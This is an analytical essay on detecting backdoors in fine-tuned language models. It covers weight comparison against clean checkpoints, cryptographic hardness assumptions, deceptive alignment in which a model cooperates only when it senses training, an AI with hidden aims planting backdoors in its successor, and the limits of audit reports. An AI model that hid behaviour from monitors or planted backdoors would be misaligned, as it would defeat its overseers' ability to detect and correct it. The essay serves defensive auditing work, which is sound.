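Many buyers of a fine-tuned model can also get the base model it started from. If they know the base model is clean, they can detect a backdoor added later by any of the constructions that use frozen random layers. The base model already contains the weights of those layers, so comparing the two files reveals any change to them.

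The proofs of Choudhary and colleagues and of Kalavasis and colleagues still hold when a buyer can compare the delivered model with the clean original, because their honest procedures also end by altering the original, and the backdoor is hidden in that alteration. But a buyer who has the original can use it instead, since it does the same job, and doesn't need to detect a backdoor.

Fine-tuning is different because the buyer wants to keep the changes it made. A proof for this case would need a description of how honest fine-tuning changes the weights, which nobody has for ordinary fine-tuning. Training with differential privacy comes closer to providing one because it adds normally distributed noise of a known size to every update to protect the training data. A dishonest trainer would therefore at least know what noise to imitate. A buyer who has the fine-tuning data can avoid the question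 by repeating the fine-tuning from the clean checkpoint, usually for far less than the original training cost.

All this depends on the checkpoint being clean. If the same firm supplied both files, both may contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other would remove the evidence. Even the random initial weights, the earliest checkpoint, may contain a planted direction, and if CLWE is hard, no efficient auditor can tell whether they do.

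### Who could have planted it

The weight-access theorems concern a trainer who can choose the random numbers or write the weights. An employee who can change the training code or an intruder on the training computers may have the same powers. An AI system with hidden aims would also have these powers if it wrote the training code for its successor.

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less control over the model, and none of the undetectability theorems covers this case. Kaneko's proof concerns rebuilding a trigger rule from known triggers, not detecting a backdoor. No one has proved that an audit of the weights can or cannot find a backdoor planted this way, and the best evidence comes from experiments.

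### When nobody planted it

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because of their analogy to deceptive alignment, a threat that involves no attacker. An advanced AI might learn to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training, and not to cooperate when those cues are missing. In this analogy, D stands for the training distribution, f for a fully cooperative model, f* for the deceptive one, and x* for an input on which the deceptive model doesn't cooperate. Their game lets the defender examine each input as it arrives, just as a developer can run a monitor alongside the model.

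The analogy fails because the triggers are chosen differently. In the game, the attacker's method has to work for a trigger drawn at random. A deceptive model's triggers instead arise from the architecture and the training data, and may be exactly the situations in which the data did not specify the right behaviour.

This undermines the learn-and-vote defence, which relies on the trigger being random. If ordinary training produced one deceptive model, similar training on that model's answers might produce more. Ten retrained models could all have learned to cooperate only during tests, and they would then all vote for the same wrong answer.

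Christiano and colleagues therefore find learning-based defences unsatisfying here. They see more promise in mechanistic defences, like the depth check for decision trees. If a defence could find the mechanism that detects when a model is in training, it shouldn't matter whether an attacker or ordinary training put it there. They admit that there are few examples of such defences.

A deceptive model may be easier to catch than a cryptographic backdoor in one respect. Ordinary users will almost never type a valid signature, however long the model stays in use, but a deceptive model's triggers need to be rare only during training. If the model responds to signs that training has ended, those signs could be common afterwards, and a monitor would have many chances to notice the change in behavior.

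Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in the informal sense that its workings are hard to reverse-engineer. Such obfuscation may defeat an auditor today, but it has no hardness proof, so better tools could overcome it.

The developer also has the training data and can keep a record of the whole training process. In the punctured-function construction, the original key would immediately expose the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training process might similarly contain enough information to expose a deceptive model. A dishonest trainer can withhold the key, but this problem doesn't arise when nobody planted the behaviour. The difficulty is the effort of searching the record, because a large training run produces an enormous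 one and no known method reliably picks out the relevant part.

### The hard problems in December 2026

In 2026, AI systems overturned several beliefs about hard problems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. In about 60 hours, the model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, despite two years of expert review. The attack reduces the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It still takes exponential time, and it doesn't affect lattice problems in general because it is specific to HAWK.

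In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain *structured* lattices, whose algebraic patterns make cryptography more efficient. The new US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, use such lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack is useful only when the degree, a measure of the size of the pattern, is far larger than the 256 to 1,024 used in the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

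The results on *unstructured* lattices matter more for backdoors. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use these lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind such systems. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) also writes that the research doesn't weaken unstructured lattices. She co-authored the 2022 backdoor paper and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. CLWE belongs with the unstructured systems because Bruna and colleagues' proof starts from problems on arbitrary lattices. The July 2026 construction also relies on such problems.

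On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. As recently as July, Bogdanov and colleagues had written that nobody expected neural networks to compromise a standardised cryptographic method. The companies named no algorithms. They say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, so CLWE is probably not involved.

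Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is harder to rule out. One of the four assumptions behind the 2021 construction concerns the Diffie–Hellman problem, versions of which underlie much of today's internet encryption. The statement is too vague to show whether the weaknesses affect the version that iO relies on. This makes little practical difference for now, because no firm can obfuscate a useful network.

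None of these announcements concerns sparse PCA, which had a weaker foundation. Its hardness rests on that of the planted clique problem. A search through all groups of vertices slightly larger than the largest clique expected by chance solves that problem in about n^(log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

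If one of these problems turned out to be easy, the consequences would differ between constructions:

| Backdoor | What must be hard | If it turned out to be easy |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, under query access | Forging signatures | The trainer could switch to another scheme, but anyone with the weights of an older model could make triggers for it |
| Random cosine features | CLWE | Auditors could detect the backdoor, even in old files |
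| Random ReLU features and noisy final layers | Sparse PCA | Auditors could detect the backdoor, even in old files |
| Frozen first layer of a deep network | Lattice problems | The backdoor would stay undetectable, but outsiders might match the key holder |
| Obfuscated models | Breaking iO | Auditors might find the hidden branch |

A computationally undetectable backdoor stays hidden only until somebody finds an algorithm that can detect it, so an auditor has a reason to keep a copy of every model they pass.

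Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a more drastic possibility, a world called Minicrypt in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. Either Learning With Errors or iO combined with one-way functions is enough to build public-key encryption. Learning With Errors and iO would therefore both fail in Minicrypt, as would the weight-access proofs that rely on them. The signature backdoor would still be undetectable to an auditor who can only submit queries.

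### Large n and real files

The backdoor theorems don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted in October 2026. The theorems need only problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve satisfiability puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables, but Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, with a computer-checked proof.

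The refutation also has no practical use yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so any puzzle that fits into a computer is smaller.

The undetectability theorems have the same limitation, so they don't guarantee that a particular file is safe from an auditor with a large computer.

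A theorem that covers every efficient algorithm also covers an AI auditor, however capable. The auditor can only show that an assumption is false or that the trainer made a mistake, and looking for mistakes may be more productive. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published cryptographic constructions. Every flaw was in how the designers had used the underlying hard problem, rather than in the problem itself. One recurring flaw was a probability distribution that differed from the one claimed. The same flaw would expose a backdoored model, which depends on closely imitating the distribution of honest models. The backdoors that Choudhary and colleagues tested, which were much stronger than their theorem allows, had a flaw of this kind.

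### What a clean audit is worth

A clean audit can't certify that a model from a capable and hostile trainer has no backdoor, even if the trainer uses no cryptography. The trainer can run every published audit tool before release, discard the versions that fail and deliver one that passes. A tool's success rate on test models is then little evidence about the delivered model, because the trainer chose one that the tool misses.

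Nobody has proved that undetectable backdoors exist in ordinary transformers, but that isn't enough to certify that a model has no backdoor. A certificate would need a proof that a particular audit catches every backdoor of a stated kind, and no audit of a language model has such a proof.

A theorem that some backdoors escape every auditor does not establish how many real backdoors a given audit catches. Suppose one model in ten has a backdoor, and an audit flags 80% of ordinary backdoors and 5% of clean models. If all the backdoors are ordinary, a model that passes has a 2.3% chance of containing one. If half are cryptographic, and the audit flags those no more often than clean models, the chance is 6.3%. If all are cryptographic, the chance is 10%, the same as before the audit.

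The value of an audit therefore depends on who might have tampered with the model. Someone who poisons public data usually can't test the finished model against the auditor's tools or choose between several versions of it. If nobody planted a behaviour, no person has deliberately hidden it, although a deceptive model might hide it during tests. For these threats, experiments with planted behaviours are a reasonable guide to how well an audit would work, though their success rates vary widely.

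Audits also limit which methods a hostile trainer can use. A trainer who expects the buyer to check the architecture, compare the weights with a trusted base model and search for memorised triggers has to avoid the easy methods. The methods with a proof of undetectability aren't yet practical, because they either don't work in an ordinary transformer or need obfuscation that takes too much computation. The trainer would have to rely on an unproved method, which a later tool might expose.

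### What an audit report can state

Some statements hold however the trainer built the model. If an auditor draws a million prompts at random from real use and finds no bad answers, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such prompts produce one. This assumes that the auditor can recognise a bad answer and that future prompts resemble the sample. On a service that handles a billion prompts a day, that rate could still mean up to about 3,000 bad answers daily. The test also gives no protection against someone who holds the backdoor key, because they don't choose prompts at random.

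An auditor with the weights can also report that the architecture matches what the buyer ordered, or list every difference from a named checkpoint. Some findings can be conclusive evidence of tampering, such as a signature check that nobody requested. A prompt that makes the model misbehave is weaker evidence, because untampered models also have adversarial examples.

No current audit can show that a language model has no backdoor. An auditor could instead report how many planted backdoors the audit caught. For example, a separate team could plant ten backdoors in similar models using only added fine-tuning data, and the auditor could report finding eight of those and no backdoor in the model being audited. That result would be useful to a buyer worried about a contractor who supplied fine-tuning data, but a buyer worried about the firm that trained the model needs evidence about the training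 itself.
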